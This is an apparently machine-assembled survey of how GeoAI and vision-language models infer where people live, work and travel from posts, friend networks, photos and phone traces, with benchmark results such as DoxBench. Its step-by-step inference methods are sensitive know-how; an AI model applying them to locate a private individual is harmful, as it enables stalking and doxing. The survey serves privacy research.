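# Geoprivacy risks from GeoAI applied to user-generated location data

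## GeoAI, location data and geoprivacy: the basic ideas

GeoAI, short for geospatial artificial intelligence, is machine learning applied to geographic data. This data includes satellite images, street photographs and road maps, as well as people's posts, check-ins and phone locations. Researchers use GeoAI to forecast traffic, direct disaster relief and track epidemics. The same methods, applied to one person's records, can reveal where that person lives, how they move, what they do and sometimes who they are. Geoprivacy, or locational privacy, is a person's control over what others learn about their past, present and future locations.

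Definitions of GeoAI and geoprivacy vary. Gao, Hu and Li (2024), in *Handbook of Geospatial Artificial Intelligence*, count knowledge graphs (databases that store facts as links between things) as part of GeoAI alongside machine learning. General-purpose language models also count as GeoAI when someone asks them a geographic question. For geoprivacy, Kessler and McKenzie (2018), in *A Geoprivacy Manifesto*, cite two definitions. Duckham and Kulik define it as people's control over when, how and how far their location reaches others. Kerski and Clark define it more narrowly, as people's ability to move through public space and reasonably expect that nobody is secretly and systematically recording them for later use. Their definition hardly covers conclusions drawn from posts that were never secret, which is why the definition above refers to what others learn. Under Helen Nissenbaum's theory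 of contextual integrity, privacy instead depends on whether information flows according to the norms of the setting in which a person shared it.

### What learned models add

Geographers drew inferences from location data long before machine learning. Geographically weighted regression, a standard older method, fits a separate equation at every place:

y(s) = β₀(s) + β₁(s)·x(s) + ε(s)

Here s is a place, y might be the price of a house there, x its floor area and ε the error. The analyst estimates the two β coefficients separately for each s, giving nearby houses more weight than distant ones. One advantage of such models, according to *Explainable AI in Spatial Analysis* (2025), is that they make their spatial assumptions explicit. The analyst must also choose x and supply a tidy table with a location in every row.

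Machine learning removes most of those requirements. In his foreword to the handbook, the geographer Michael Goodchild observes that its methods are not based on any particular science of places, and that they have been more successful at prediction than at explanation. He considers this a shortcoming for science, but someone looking for a person's home address needs only a correct answer, not a theory of why people live where they do.

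Learned models also accept messy input. In *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Foundation Models for Geospatial Artificial Intelligence*, Mai, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested general-purpose language models on picking place names out of text. On one difficult dataset, GPT2-XL, an early model given only eight worked examples, scored over 2.5 percent higher than NeuroTPR, a purpose-built system trained on 599 labeled tweets and on sentences from 3,000 Wikipedia articles. On the harder task of finding more specific location descriptions in tweets, such as home addresses and roads, GPT-3 found a larger share of the true descriptions than any rival. It also returned many false ones, partly because it can generate words that the tweet does not contain. In 2023, general models still did worse than specialized ones on images. The campaign group Privacy International demonstrates in *Nowhere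 to Hide?* that newer vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, can infer where a photo was taken.

GeoAI also lowers the cost of locating people. Suppose a human analyst needs an hour to read one person's posts and identify their likely neighborhood. Doing this for a million people would take a million hours, or about five hundred working years. A trained model can do it for the price of computing time. People without fame or enemies used to have an accidental protection, because locating them was not worth an analyst's time.

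Lack of skill was another barrier. *GeoAnalystBench* (2025), a test of how well language models plan and code spatial analyses, reports that they already help people with no training in geographic information systems (GIS, the software for mapping and analyzing spatial data), though it was unclear whether the models work through a problem in the ordered way a trained analyst does. Subramanian and Jain (2026), in *Toward Governance-Aware Autonomous GIS*, also expect everyday language to open these tools to non-specialists. To illustrate the privacy risk, they use the 2018 heatmap from the fitness app Strava, which they label as a case from before language models. There is good reason to think that language models widen access to spatial analysis, but there is still little documented harm from plain-language tools.

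### Three kinds of location data

User-generated location data is location information that people produce by posting, checking in, tagging or using apps, whether or not they mean to disclose it. It consists of places that users state, places that their words, photos or friends imply, and positions that apps record in the background. The table gives an example of each for an invented user, Mara. Her coordinates fall in open sea off West Africa, so they match nobody's home.

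| | Stated place | Implied place | Background position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented record | mara_k checked in at Harbor Street Climbing Gym, Saturday 14 March 2026, 10:42 | mara_k, Tuesday 17 March 2026: "Third morning in a row the ferry horn wakes me at 5:40. At least the bakery downstairs is open." | Device 7c1e09, 17 March 2026, 02:15:08, latitude 0.00412, longitude 0.00187, accuracy 12 m |
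| Precision | One venue, or a whole city if she tags only the city | Anything from a country to a single building, with no stated margin of error | Often within 10 m by satellite, coarser by cell tower |
| Density | A few a week, at moments she picks | As often as she posts | 288 a day at one reading every five minutes, nights included |
| Who holds it | The platform and whoever can see the check-in | The platform and whoever can see or copy the post | The app's maker, companies whose code runs inside the app, and their customers |

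The fifth decimal place of a latitude corresponds to about 1.1 meters on the ground, so the coordinates look more exact than the 12-meter accuracy allows. The number of readings matters more than the number of decimal places. Mara might check in 150 times a year, always at places she is happy to mention. Her phone, recording her location every five minutes, produces about 105,000 readings a year, and the ones from two in the morning are the most revealing.

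A record can reveal a location without containing coordinates. Kessler and McKenzie follow an imaginary couple, Jane and Tom, through their errands and count a dozen parties that learn where they are, including a subway operator, two credit card companies and a toll station. Several of these parties hold only a turnstile number or a restaurant name, which anyone can look up on a map. Those records are created only when someone swipes a card or makes a payment, but the phone network can locate a phone whenever it is on, because the phone stays in contact with nearby cell towers.

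Implied places are the hardest for a user to keep private. Mara may switch off every location setting and still mention the ferry, or a friend may post a photo of a dinner Mara told nobody about. One of Kessler and McKenzie's 21 theses is that hiding coordinates is not enough, because interests, activities and the timing of posts also point to places.

### Why "volunteered" is a poor word

Geographers' best-known term for geographic data from ordinary people is volunteered geographic information. Goodchild coined it in *Citizens as Sensors* in 2007, when large numbers of private citizens, mostly untrained, had begun creating geographic information, work that official agencies had done for centuries. His examples were OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers draw; Wikimapia, where anyone could outline and describe a place, and which had 4.8 million entries; and the photo site Flickr, whose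 users were placing roughly 2.8 million pictures a month on the map. He thought people did this out of altruism, for self-promotion, or to share things with friends on sites that happened to be open to everyone. In the abstract he asks whether the practice will threaten privacy, but he never takes up the question in the article. He does note near the end that tools already existed to scan web text for place names and map the results, and that such sources could serve military and commercial intelligence.

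The word "volunteered" suits someone who spends an evening drawing streets for OpenStreetMap. It fits Mara's check-in fairly well, her ferry post less well, and the reading from 02:15 hardly at all. Harvey (2013), in *To volunteer or to contribute locational information?*, proposed keeping "volunteered" for data that people supply under an opt-in agreement and using "contributed" for data that a company collects unless the person opts out. Kessler and McKenzie use a stronger term, "coerced geographic information", for cases such as flashlight apps and games that collect locations they don't need. They also cite a 2017 study of apps that register shop visits by using the phone's microphone to detect ultrasound from loudspeakers in the shop, which customers can't hear.

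### What can come out, and who wants it

Such data can lead to three kinds of disclosure. Location disclosure means someone learns where a person is, was or will be. Attribute disclosure means someone learns a trait or an activity, such as an illness, a religion or attendance at job interviews. Identity disclosure means someone learns which named person a record belongs to. Each can happen without the others. If every device that stays overnight in one building is also taken to the same mosque on Fridays, an observer can infer a resident's probable religion without knowing which trace is theirs.

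Location data can cause harm even when no individual stands out. Strava's heatmap merged many users' exercise routes and showed no names, yet it exposed movements at military bases in conflict zones. *Moving beyond anonymity* criticizes location privacy research for concentrating on whether data identifies individuals, and the Strava case supports this criticism.

The kind of disclosure a party seeks depends on what it already has. A platform has the user's account and often their name, and it gains by learning attributes that help it sell advertising. A location data broker, which buys, combines and sells location records, may hold long traces under device codes, and a customer can add the names. Police may start with a place and a time. Kessler and McKenzie recount that after left-wing activists blocked a neo-Nazi march in Dresden in 2011, the authorities registered the phone numbers of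 thousands of people from nearby cell towers, which drew people who had done nothing wrong into an investigation.

Employers already know a person's name and want to know where that person is, which a company phone can reveal. Insurers pay for their data. Customers of one American car insurer saved an average of $150 in 2015 by accepting a device that reports their driving. A stalker also starts with a name, but is the only one of these parties who cares about a single person. The stalker therefore needs one correct answer, whereas a platform can tolerate many errors if it does well on average.

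People seem to want more money for their location data when it will be used commercially. In one experiment that Kessler and McKenzie cite, 74 participants asked for £10 for a month of constant tracking for academic use and £20 for commercial use. In a later one with 1,200 participants, the figures were €40–50 and €80–90.

### Why location differs from other personal data

Kessler and McKenzie open their theses by claiming that location differs substantially from other personal information. They argue this partly because location is easy to collect: phones carry the sensors, and an app developer needs only a few lines of code to read them. Users also have more reason to share their location than other information, because it makes services more useful. Telling a bank more about oneself seldom improves its service, but a search for a pediatrician is useless if it ignores where the parent lives.

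The other part concerns what can be inferred from the data. A person's home and workplace alone suggest their social and economic bracket, and repeated visits to a school or a hospital suggest more about them. These inferences may be wrong, and the user may never learn that anyone made them. Kessler and McKenzie give the example of a person who never goes to a gym but is in perfect health. They also cite people who were accused of crimes committed by strangers because they lived near the default location that a service returned for internet addresses it could not place.

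Kessler and McKenzie themselves raise the objection that geoprivacy is just a special case of information privacy. Purchases and search histories also reveal illness and income, and companies collect them just as quietly, so ease of capture and the temptation to share are differences of degree. A stronger reason to treat geoprivacy separately is that location data links information across sources, as McKenzie, Zhang and Gambs stress in their handbook chapter *Privacy and Ethics in GeoAI*. Place and time work as a shared key between databases. A gym's entry log and an advertising company's device records may have no name or number in common, but they can still be joined if both put somebody at the same door at 10:42 on the same Saturday. Location also leads to a physical person, which a shopping list does not.

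General-purpose models could make such joins without anyone planning them. *Building Privacy-Preserving and Secure Geospatial Artificial Intelligence Foundation Models* (Rao, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical vision-language model that has learned from social media which people say they live in a particular building, and lists those residents when a user uploads a picture of it. The paper reports no instance of this happening.

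### The order of the inference steps

The first step from a post to a person is to place a single item on the map. Mara's ferry horn and bakery, for example, narrow the location to a limited number of buildings near a terminal. Many placed items, or a run of background positions, form a trace, which is a time-ordered list of places for one person or device. Places that recur at regular hours are her anchor places, above all home and work, and together they show her routine. The routine helps to fill in hours with no record and to predict where she will go next. Matching her stops to points of interest (mapped venues with a category, such as a clinic or a church) suggests what she was doing there, which supports guesses about her health, beliefs or income. The last step links the trace to a name, for example by finding that device 7c1e09 was at the climbing gym when mara_k checked in.

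Few seekers need the whole chain. A broker with phone data starts from coordinates, and a stalker starts from the name. Errors build up with each step. If each of five steps were right 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, all five would be right only 33 percent of the time. Repeated observations reduce errors, because thirty nights at one address correct a stray reading. Only a comparison with the truth can show how far these effects offset each other, and Kounadi and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy Threats and Protection Recommendations for the Use of Geosocial Network Data*, found that few studies of such inferences had made one. In one study that tried to detect cell phone users' homes and workplaces, the researchers had 12 subscribers to check their results against.

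## Working out where a post was made from its words and pictures

Most posts come without coordinates. Luceri, Andreoletti and Giordano noted in *Infringement of Tweets Geo-Location Privacy* (2019) that fewer than 1 percent of tweets carry a geotag, a position the user chose to attach. Anyone locating the rest has to work from what users wrote, whom they know and what they photographed.

A post can also point to several places. Luceri and colleagues distinguish the author's home, the places the text mentions and the place where the author was when posting. Mara's ferry post points to her home. If she complained from an airport gate that her flight to Lisbon was late, the post would name only a city she had not yet reached. According to *A Guide to Using Social Media as a Geospatial Lens* (2026), some names serve only as points of comparison, so whoever maps a post has to decide which name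 matters.

### Words that people use more in one place than elsewhere

Early work on text relied on location-indicative words, which people in one area use far more often than people elsewhere. Street names and local sports teams are obvious examples, but dialect words and regional foods work too. In 2010, Cheng, Caverlee and Lee used such words to estimate Twitter users' home cities from the text of their tweets alone. The simplest way to combine several words is Bayes' rule:

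P(c | w₁, …, wₙ) ∝ P(c) × P(w₁ | c) × … × P(wₙ | c)

Here c is a city and w₁ to wₙ are the words in a person's posts. P(c) is the share of all users who live in c, and P(w | c) is how often residents of c use the word w.

Weak clues add up quickly. Suppose that 1 percent of users live in Mara's city and that its residents write "ferry" 20 times as often as other people. One use of the word raises the probability that Mara lives there from 1 percent to about 17 percent. Another word that is five times as common there, perhaps the local name for a pastry, raises it to about 50 percent. This calculation treats the words as independent clues, but they usually aren't. Someone who writes "ferry" is also likely to write "terminal", so counting both in full overstates the probability.

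The method needs a set of users whose cities the analyst already knows. These are hard to find on Reddit, a site of themed forums where people write under pseudonyms, because posts have no location attached and few name one. According to *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026), the best-documented way around this is a method that Harrigian published in 2018. It first looks for statements such as "I live in" followed by a place, and checks the place against a directory of place names. A model then learns from those users' words, the forums they use and the times at which they post, and predicts a city for people who have never stated one. Posting times help because they suggest when a user is asleep. For example, someone who is silent every day from 06:00 to 13:00 Greenwich time probably lives in North America.

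A user who writes "I live in Leeds" helps a model locate neighbors who don't say where they live. The predictions also reflect where the site's users are. Reddit's users are concentrated in a few large American states and in English-speaking countries, so a model can score well on average by favoring those places while doing badly for users elsewhere.

### What friends give away

Luceri and colleagues tested how well a model could locate people without reading their posts. They used about 2.2 million tweets that 6,082 people had sent within 100 km of the center of New York over 31 days, and counted two users as friends if they followed each other. For each three-hour slot in that period, they built a friendship network with every user at their latest known position. They then trained a graph neural network on these networks. This kind of model passes information along a network's links, so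 its estimate for one user draws on the positions of friends and of friends' friends. Another component learned how positions change from one slot to the next.

The researchers then hid most of the geotags and had the model predict them. With 1 percent of tweets still tagged, it placed 13 percent of the hidden ones within 1 km, with a mean error of 17 km. With 10 percent tagged, it placed 45 percent within 1 km, and the mean error fell to 5.3 km. The share within 1 km rose to 57 percent with 30 percent tagged and was no higher with 90 percent tagged. Luceri and colleagues concluded that once a tenth of users tag their tweets, everyone else's privacy is seriously at risk.

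Twitter's real share of geotagged tweets was below that threshold, at less than 1 percent, and the model did poorly at that level. Everyone in the data was in or near one city, so errors of thousands of kilometers were impossible. The inputs also included each user's own last visible geotag, so some of the accuracy may come from users' own past positions rather than their friends'. A stranger working from public tags would therefore be less accurate than the reported figure. A platform might not be, since it may hold positions for far more than a tenth of its users, whether or not they publish them.

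### Language models and ordinary comments

Methods based on word counts or friendship networks require training data from the area in question. A large language model already has the geographic knowledge, and it can use a clue that appears only once. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains online about waiting at a nasty intersection for a hook turn, which is a right turn made from the left-hand lane and is associated above all with Melbourne. When tested, OpenAI's GPT-4 named Melbourne and explained why.

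Researchers tested how well language models infer personal details from online comments, using 520 public Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. They first spent about 112 hours reading the profiles and recording what they could infer about eight attributes, including location, age, income and occupation. Of their 1,184 labels, 251 concerned location, and they rated 49 of those as hard enough to justify using a search engine. They then gave the comments to nine language models, without the forum names that the human readers had seen. The best model's first answer was right about 85 percent of the time, and one of its top three answers was right about 95 percent of the time. It cost about a hundredth as much as the human readers and took a 240th of the time, which would be about half an hour for these profiles.

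The 85 percent figure covers all eight attributes, not location alone. The researchers inferred the correct answers themselves, without confirmation from the users, so if a clue misled both the researchers and the model, the model's wrong answer would count as correct. The sample came from 381 forums that the researchers picked because people there tend to reveal personal details, and a model would have much less to work with from someone who posts only about chess openings.

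Several vague clues can together suggest where a post was written. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) discusses a comment that mentions traffic near the "Industrial Area" roundabout, a mall that fills up before Maghrib (the Muslim sunset prayer), and a bill of 28 for snacks and karak, a spiced milk tea. The comment names no country or currency, but malls and roundabouts suggest the Gulf region, and the district name and karak price together point to Qatar. The commenter also remembers coming home from school to watch the 2010 Asian Games, which reveals their approximate age.

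In September 2026, Khan, He and colleagues reported on *GraphProfiler*, which turns a person's post history into a network of facts, each linked to the post it came from. It inferred attributes correctly 86.7 percent of the time on SynthPAI, a benchmark of synthetic profiles covering eight attributes, and 84.6 percent of the time on another benchmark, PANDORA. Strong profilers that only read the text did about as well, scoring within two points on SynthPAI, but GraphProfiler also cites supporting posts for over 98 percent of its predictions. Khan and colleagues want users to be able to delete or rewrite the few posts that expose them, though a stalker could use the same citations to check a guess.

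Text usually reveals a city or district, but seldom an exact address. Language models also handle coordinates poorly. In *GPSBench* (2026), they did well at matching coordinates to countries, but every model scored below 25 percent at the city level. This weakness does not protect users, because any online map converts place names into coordinates for free.

### Four ways to place a photograph

Many phones store coordinates in a photo's hidden data, and many people know to remove them. The methods described here use only what the picture shows. *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts these methods by how they use reference data, the geotagged photos that a method trains on or searches.

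Classification methods divide the Earth into cells and train a model to estimate the probability that a photo was taken in each one. The predicted location is a point in the most probable cell. Smaller cells allow more precise predictions but leave fewer training photos per cell.

A retrieval system converts every photo into a list of numbers, so photos that look alike have similar lists. It finds the reference photo whose list is closest to the new photo's and copies its location. The estimate can be accurate to a few meters if the reference collection includes a photo of the same spot, but without one it can be on the wrong continent.

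Generative models produce coordinates directly. They learn a probability distribution over locations for each photo, so they can show that a beach might be in Portugal or Morocco, whereas averaging the two would give a point in the sea.

The newest approach is to ask a vision-language model where a photo was taken. The model can read a shop sign, recognize a style of roof or a species of tree, and combine these clues with what it learned from general text and images. The user needs no geotagged photos or engineering skill. Some systems combine approaches, such as GeoRanker, which retrieves similar photos and then has a vision-language model rank the candidate locations.

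Researchers score all of these by the distance d between the predicted and the true position along the Earth's surface:

d = 2R · arcsin √( sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ · cos φ′ · sin²(Δλ/2) )

R is the Earth's radius of 6,371 km, φ and φ′ are the true and predicted latitudes, and Δφ and Δλ are the differences in latitude and longitude. Accuracy at a given radius is the share of photos with d no larger than that radius. By convention, 1 km stands for the right street, 25 km for the right city, 200 km for the right region and 750 km for the right country.

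The smallest of these, "street level," is less precise than its name suggests. A circle with a radius of 1 km covers about 3.1 square kilometers, which would hold some 31,000 people in a city with 10,000 residents per square kilometer. An estimate within 1 km of the true location is enough for a stalker to know which neighborhood to search, but not which home.

### Tests on everyday photos

The choice of test photos affects the score at least as much as the choice of model. Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on four sets of images in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*. The strongest, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, placed 61 percent of 1,000 images chosen to resemble social media posts within 1 km of their true location. It placed 19 percent within 1 km on Im2GPS3k, a set of about 3,000 Flickr photos, and only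 11.6 percent within 100 km on a set of 500 street views from around the world.

About 85 percent of the images resembling social media posts contain text, so many of the successes may come from reading a business's name and knowing where it is. That doesn't reduce the risk, because people tend to photograph cafés rather than empty roads. The best model with downloadable weights, Qwen-2.5-72B, reached 36 percent on the same images. Several models often gave no usable answer, partly because they refused. OpenAI's o3 failed to answer a third of the time but still had the best average accuracy for cities (41 percent) and countries (78 percent).

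Privacy International's February 2026 report and the work of Grainge and colleagues come from the same research project, funded by the UK AI Security Institute, so they are not independent evidence. The report says that vision-language models can determine where "any given photo" was taken with striking speed and accuracy, but the street-view result contradicts "any". The report makes a more defensible point when it says that removing the GPS data from a photo no longer keeps its location private, and that most people do not know this. It also cautions that how closed commercial models arrive at their answers is hard to tell.

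Photos taken at or near people's homes matter most for privacy, and ordinary benchmarks contain few of them. Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Doxing via the Lens*, therefore built DoxBench from 500 photos they took with iPhones in six parts of California. They staged more than 100 scenes with themselves as subjects. Some photos show a person in a public place, some a home or yard with nobody in it, and some a person at home. They also included reflections in car bodies and glass because of a 2019 case in which a stalker located a Japanese singer from a reflection in her eyes.

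One study compared 13 models with 268 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks. The participants could search the web but had less than six months' experience of locating photos. A guess counted as a hit if it fell within 564 meters of the correct location, the radius that California's privacy law uses to define precise geolocation. The participants' hit rate was 6.0 percent, compared with 19.7 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 17.4 percent for GPT-5. GPT-5's rate rose to 22.0 percent when it could make three guesses.

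Median errors in this test need careful reading, because they cover only the photos that a model answered. GPT-4o had a median error of just 0.4 km, but it answered 13 percent of the time. Luo and colleagues combine the two quantities in a score that they call GLARE:

GLARE = 100 × [ H + V · log₂( A₀ / (π · d₅₀ · d̄) ) ]

V is the share of photos that the model answered, H is a small term that depends only on V, A₀ is the land area of the Earth, and d₅₀ and d̄ are the median and mean errors in kilometers. The product π · d₅₀ · d̄ behaves like the area someone would still have to search. It is about 16,400 square kilometers for the human participants and about 154 for GPT-5.

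Homes were harder to locate than public scenes. The hit rate with one guess was about 11 percentage points lower for photos of homes without people than for photos of people in public, and almost 3 points lower still for photos of people at home. For the reflection photos it was 3.5 percent. The lower rates are some comfort, but a photo of a house can reveal where a family will be that night rather than only where someone once took a selfie.

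DoxBench supports the claim that these models beat an untrained person with a web browser. It does not compare them with skilled investigators, or with a stalker more motivated than a paid crowd worker. Nearly all the photos come from one American state, and the researchers deliberately included house numbers and license plates in some.

*Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) removed several of these advantages. It used 525 outdoor photos from six world regions and excluded famous landmarks and anything that directly stated a location. Google's Gemini-3-Flash placed 25.7 percent of the photos within 1 km and 58.5 percent within 25 km, for about 17 cents per photo. GPT-5-mini placed 17.0 and 48.4 percent within those distances, for about 12 cents per photo. Broad features such as climate, terrain and building density mostly narrowed the search to a region, while small local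 details identified the exact spot. The study also tested a way of editing those details before posting.

At these prices, running 500 of one person's photos through Gemini-3-Flash would cost about $87. If the same success rate held, the model would place about 130 of them within 1 km of where they were taken. The person running the search would not know which 130, unless several answers clustered around the same place.

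### Where the models do badly

Accuracy differs widely between places, which worldwide averages don't show. *AI Knows Where You Are* (Wang, Shao and Kim, 2025) tested ten models from April 2025 on 1,080 street views from across South Korea. The images cover four groups of cities and counties, from Seoul to rural areas, and nine types of place. Given only the image, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, placed 3.5 percent within 100 meters of the true location, 16 percent within 1 km and 42 percent within 20 km. It placed 67 percent within 100 km, but that figure means little because a circle of that radius covers about a third of South Korea.

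Across the ten models, accuracy within 20 km was 37 percent for urban scenes and 14 percent for rural ones. It was 35 percent for images with text and 28 percent for images without it. Winter scenes were harder than summer scenes, perhaps because snow hides useful detail. Tourist sites and landmarks were the easiest to place precisely, while housing and natural landscapes were the hardest. The low accuracy for housing is consistent with the DoxBench result, and Wang and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that residential streets tend to look alike.

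The errors also lean in one direction. Models placed many photos of mid-sized Korean cities in Seoul. Wang and colleagues measured this tendency with Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of a model's answers that name city i. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 5.06 bits, as varied as an even choice among 33 cities. Qwen2-VL-72B scored 1.91 bits, equivalent to an even choice among fewer than four. This bias gives some protection to people outside the capital, but anyone who relies on a model to check where a photo was taken gets predictably wrong answers.

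Photos on social media usually come with words, which can help or mislead a model. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with two kinds of caption. When captions resembled check-ins and named the location or its surroundings, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy within 1 km rose from 16 to 56 percent. Weaker models gained even more at coarser distances, with LLaMA-3.2-90B rising from 28 to 83 percent within 20 km. Ordinary captions about daily life had mixed effects, raising o3's accuracy within 1 km from 10 to 14 percent but lowering GPT-4o's from 7.6 to 5.8 percent. The researchers suspect that a vague phrase, such as a convenience store near a subway, leads a model to focus on the wrong details. An AI model wrote all the captions, but Korean readers judged 63 percent of a sample to be written by people.

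A false location hint can do more damage than a vague one. *GeoContext* (2026) tested five vision-language models on photos accompanied by a reference point at varying distances from the true location. Moving that point from 0.5 km to 6 km away multiplied the error by 2.8, compared with no change if a model had ignored the hint and about a ninefold increase if it had always repeated it. The strongest model was the least sensitive to the hint, and for four of the five the effect was roughly twice as strong at sites classed as illegible. Models also confirmed false claims about where a photo was taken. A misleading city tag might therefore hide someone who posts a picture, or it might equally lead a model to confirm a false accusation that somebody was at a particular place.

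### Recognizing the photographer instead of the place

In November 2026, Jiang and colleagues showed that standard benchmarks for locating photos had been measuring more than location, because many test photos came from photographers (uploading accounts) who also had photos in the reference data. Of the five benchmarks they examined, the share of such test photos was 98 percent for OSV-5M, a collection of street views, 75 percent for YFCC4k and 70 percent for YFCC26k, both from Flickr, and 56 percent for MP16-Reason-Test. Im2GPS3k had no overlap, but its 2,997 images come from only 198 photographers.

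One person's photos tend to share a camera, a style and a region, so a system can place a new photo by matching it to others from the same account without recognizing anything about the place. In OSV-5M, test images are at least 1 km from training images and no continuous drive is split between the two sets, to prevent easy matches. But a driver's Monday trip can still be in the training set and their Tuesday trip in the test set.

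To measure the effect, Jiang and colleagues removed all of the test photographers' photos from the reference data. Because this made the data smaller, they also built a control set of the same size by removing photos at random. On OSV-5M, the random removal changed the share of photos placed in the right country by at most 1.24 points. Compared with the control, removing the test photographers' photos lowered that share by 27 to 39 points, from 73.2 to 46.6 percent for the generative method PLONK, from 69.6 to 42.4 percent for retrieval of the most similar photo, and from 59.3 to 20.3 percent for a classifier.

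Removing a photographer might also leave a remote area with no training photos, which would lower accuracy for a different reason. Jiang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on the 95,303 test images, three quarters of the total, from areas that still had training photos. Accuracy still fell by 25 to 36 points. It did not fall for test photographers who remained in the training data.

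The researchers then traced the effect to individual matches. In the street-view test, when the photographer had other photos in the database, the closest match came from that same photographer 58 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent expected from choosing at random among photos about equally far from the true location. When the researchers replaced these matches with the best match from somebody else, accuracy on the affected photos fell from 93 to 48 percent. In the Flickr test, the share of affected photos placed within 1 km fell from 78 to 5 percent. The systems also favored the same photographer's images over equally similar images by other people, perhaps because of traces left by the camera.

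General-purpose vision-language models use no reference data, so their scores did not change, but their ranks did. On OSV-5M, Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash rose from fourth to first and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol from sixth to second. On YFCC4k, Gemini rose from third to first and GPT from fifth to second. The table gives the percentage of YFCC4k photos within each distance.

| Method | Reference photos | 1 km | 25 km | 200 km | 750 km |
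|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoRanker | Original database | 32.7 | 43.4 | 54.0 | 69.8 |
| GeoRanker | Random photos removed (control) | 25.1 | 37.2 | 48.8 | 66.4 |
| GeoRanker | Test photographers removed | 12.1 | 24.4 | 38.2 | 59.6 |
| Most similar photo | Original database | 27.3 | 35.5 | 43.9 | 59.4 |
| Most similar photo | Random photos removed (control) | 18.9 | 28.3 | 37.6 | 54.8 |
| Most similar photo | Test photographers removed | 8.3 | 17.0 | 27.4 | 47.0 |
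| Gemini-3.8-Flash | None | 24.3 | 41.0 | 54.9 | 70.3 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | None | 17.2 | 29.0 | 40.3 | 56.3 |

The control lowers the scores here because the original database contained 467 of the 4,536 test photos themselves, which the researchers also took out.

Two things could have inflated the general models' scores. First, they might have memorized geotagged Flickr photos during training. Jiang and colleagues looked for suspiciously exact answers and found that only about 0.5 percent fell within 10 meters of the true location, compared with 14 percent for G3, a retrieval system whose database held some of the test photos. The second problem is more serious: 274 of the 5,000 street views used for the ranking have GPS coordinates printed on them. Gemini-3.8-Flash placed about 348 of the 5,000 within 1 km, and reading those coordinates could account for most of them. However, the two general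 models would still lead the country ranking even if all 274 images counted as failures for them and for no other system.

These results appear to shift the greater risk from specialized systems to general models. Specialized systems ranked higher in earlier tests, and Mai and colleagues still found them ahead on images in 2023, but building one takes engineers and a database of millions of photos. For people whose photos are in no reference collection, the strongest tools are now general models, which anyone can use for a few cents a photo. The most realistic estimate of their precision comes from Jiang and colleagues and Shi and colleagues, who both found, on different sets of photos, that the best model located about one photo in four to within 1 km.

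The older scores remain a fair guide for people who have published many geotagged photos. GeoRanker beat Gemini-3.8-Flash by 6 points at 1 km when the photographer had other photos in the database, and lost by 9 when the photographer had none. Anyone with an archive of a person's geotagged photos can compare a new, untagged photo with them, and a platform that stores its users' geotagged uploads already has such an archive for each of those users.

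## Finding a person's home, workplace and routine

A single located post or photo shows where someone was at one moment. Finding their home, workplace and routine requires a series of locations over time, such as geotagged tweets or readings that an app takes in the background. Analysts usually clean the data, identify periods when the person stayed in one place, group the stays by place, and use the time of day to label each group, for example as home or work. Most of these methods are simple rules, much cruder than the models that locate photos, but with dense data they can find a home to within tens of meters.

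### From readings to stays

Cleaning removes readings that cannot be right. If a phone appears 5 km away one minute after its last reading and is back a minute later, it would have needed to travel at 300 km/h, so the analyst deletes that reading. The remaining readings still scatter by several meters, even when the phone is lying on a table.

The next step separates time spent somewhere from time spent moving. In a common definition, a run of readings from number i to number j is a stay if

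dist(pᵢ, pₖ) ≤ D for every reading k in the run, tⱼ − tᵢ ≥ T, and no gap between consecutive readings exceeds G

Here p is a position and t its time. The analyst chooses the distance D, the minimum duration T and the longest permitted gap G. *Mobile Phone Application Data for Activity Plan Generation* (2024) uses 30 meters, 15 minutes and 3 hours. *IBAD* (2026) uses 200 meters, 30 minutes and 12 hours. The 12-hour gap lets a night at home with no recorded positions count as one visit.

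Each setting can cause errors. If D is too small, scatter breaks one stay into several, and if D is too large, a café merges with the clinic next door. *The Effect of Limited Mobility on the Experienced Segregation of Foreign-born Minorities* (2024) describes the danger of a large G. Suppose Mara's phone records her at home at 09:00 and 11:30, with nothing in between. If G is three hours, these records become one long stay, which hides her trip to the dentist. *Garden city* (2024) uses simulated traces to show that strict settings can also miss a stop at a large site or split it in two.

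The next step is to group stays at the same place on different days, such as Tuesday's and Wednesday's stays at the office. DBSCAN, a widely used clustering algorithm, starts a cluster wherever enough points lie within a set radius of one another, adds their neighbors, and treats isolated points as noise. It can also merge a row of points 25 meters apart into one cluster as long as a street.

### Labeling places by the clock

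The simplest labeling rule divides the map into square cells instead of clustering the readings. Home is the cell with the most readings from 22:00 to 06:00, and work is the cell with the most from 09:00 to 17:00 on weekdays. De Sojo, Lucchini and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing validated standards for Home and Work location Detection*, checked the habits behind such rules on about 5,100 people from more than 80 countries. The probability of being at home was about 75 percent between midnight and 06:00, but the probability of being at work was only about 50 percent between 09:00 and 16:00 on workdays, so workplaces are harder to find.

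Suppose Mara works days in a hospital's accounts office, and her neighbor Idris works there as a nurse from 22:00 to 06:00, five nights a week. Each phone records its position every five minutes for four weeks, giving 2,688 night readings and 1,920 weekday daytime readings. The table shows the four cells that matter, and the few remaining readings fall elsewhere.

| Cell | Mara, night | Mara, day | Idris, night | Idris, day |
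|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building by the ferry terminal | 2,400 | 240 | 768 | 1,700 |
| Hospital | 0 | 1,480 | 1,920 | 0 |
| Climbing gym | 20 | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Mara's partner's building | 192 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rule is right about Mara, but it labels the hospital where Idris works as his home and his apartment building as his workplace. An analyst might notice that a hospital is an unlikely home, but would have no such reason to doubt the result if Idris worked in a hotel or in a warehouse with apartments above it.

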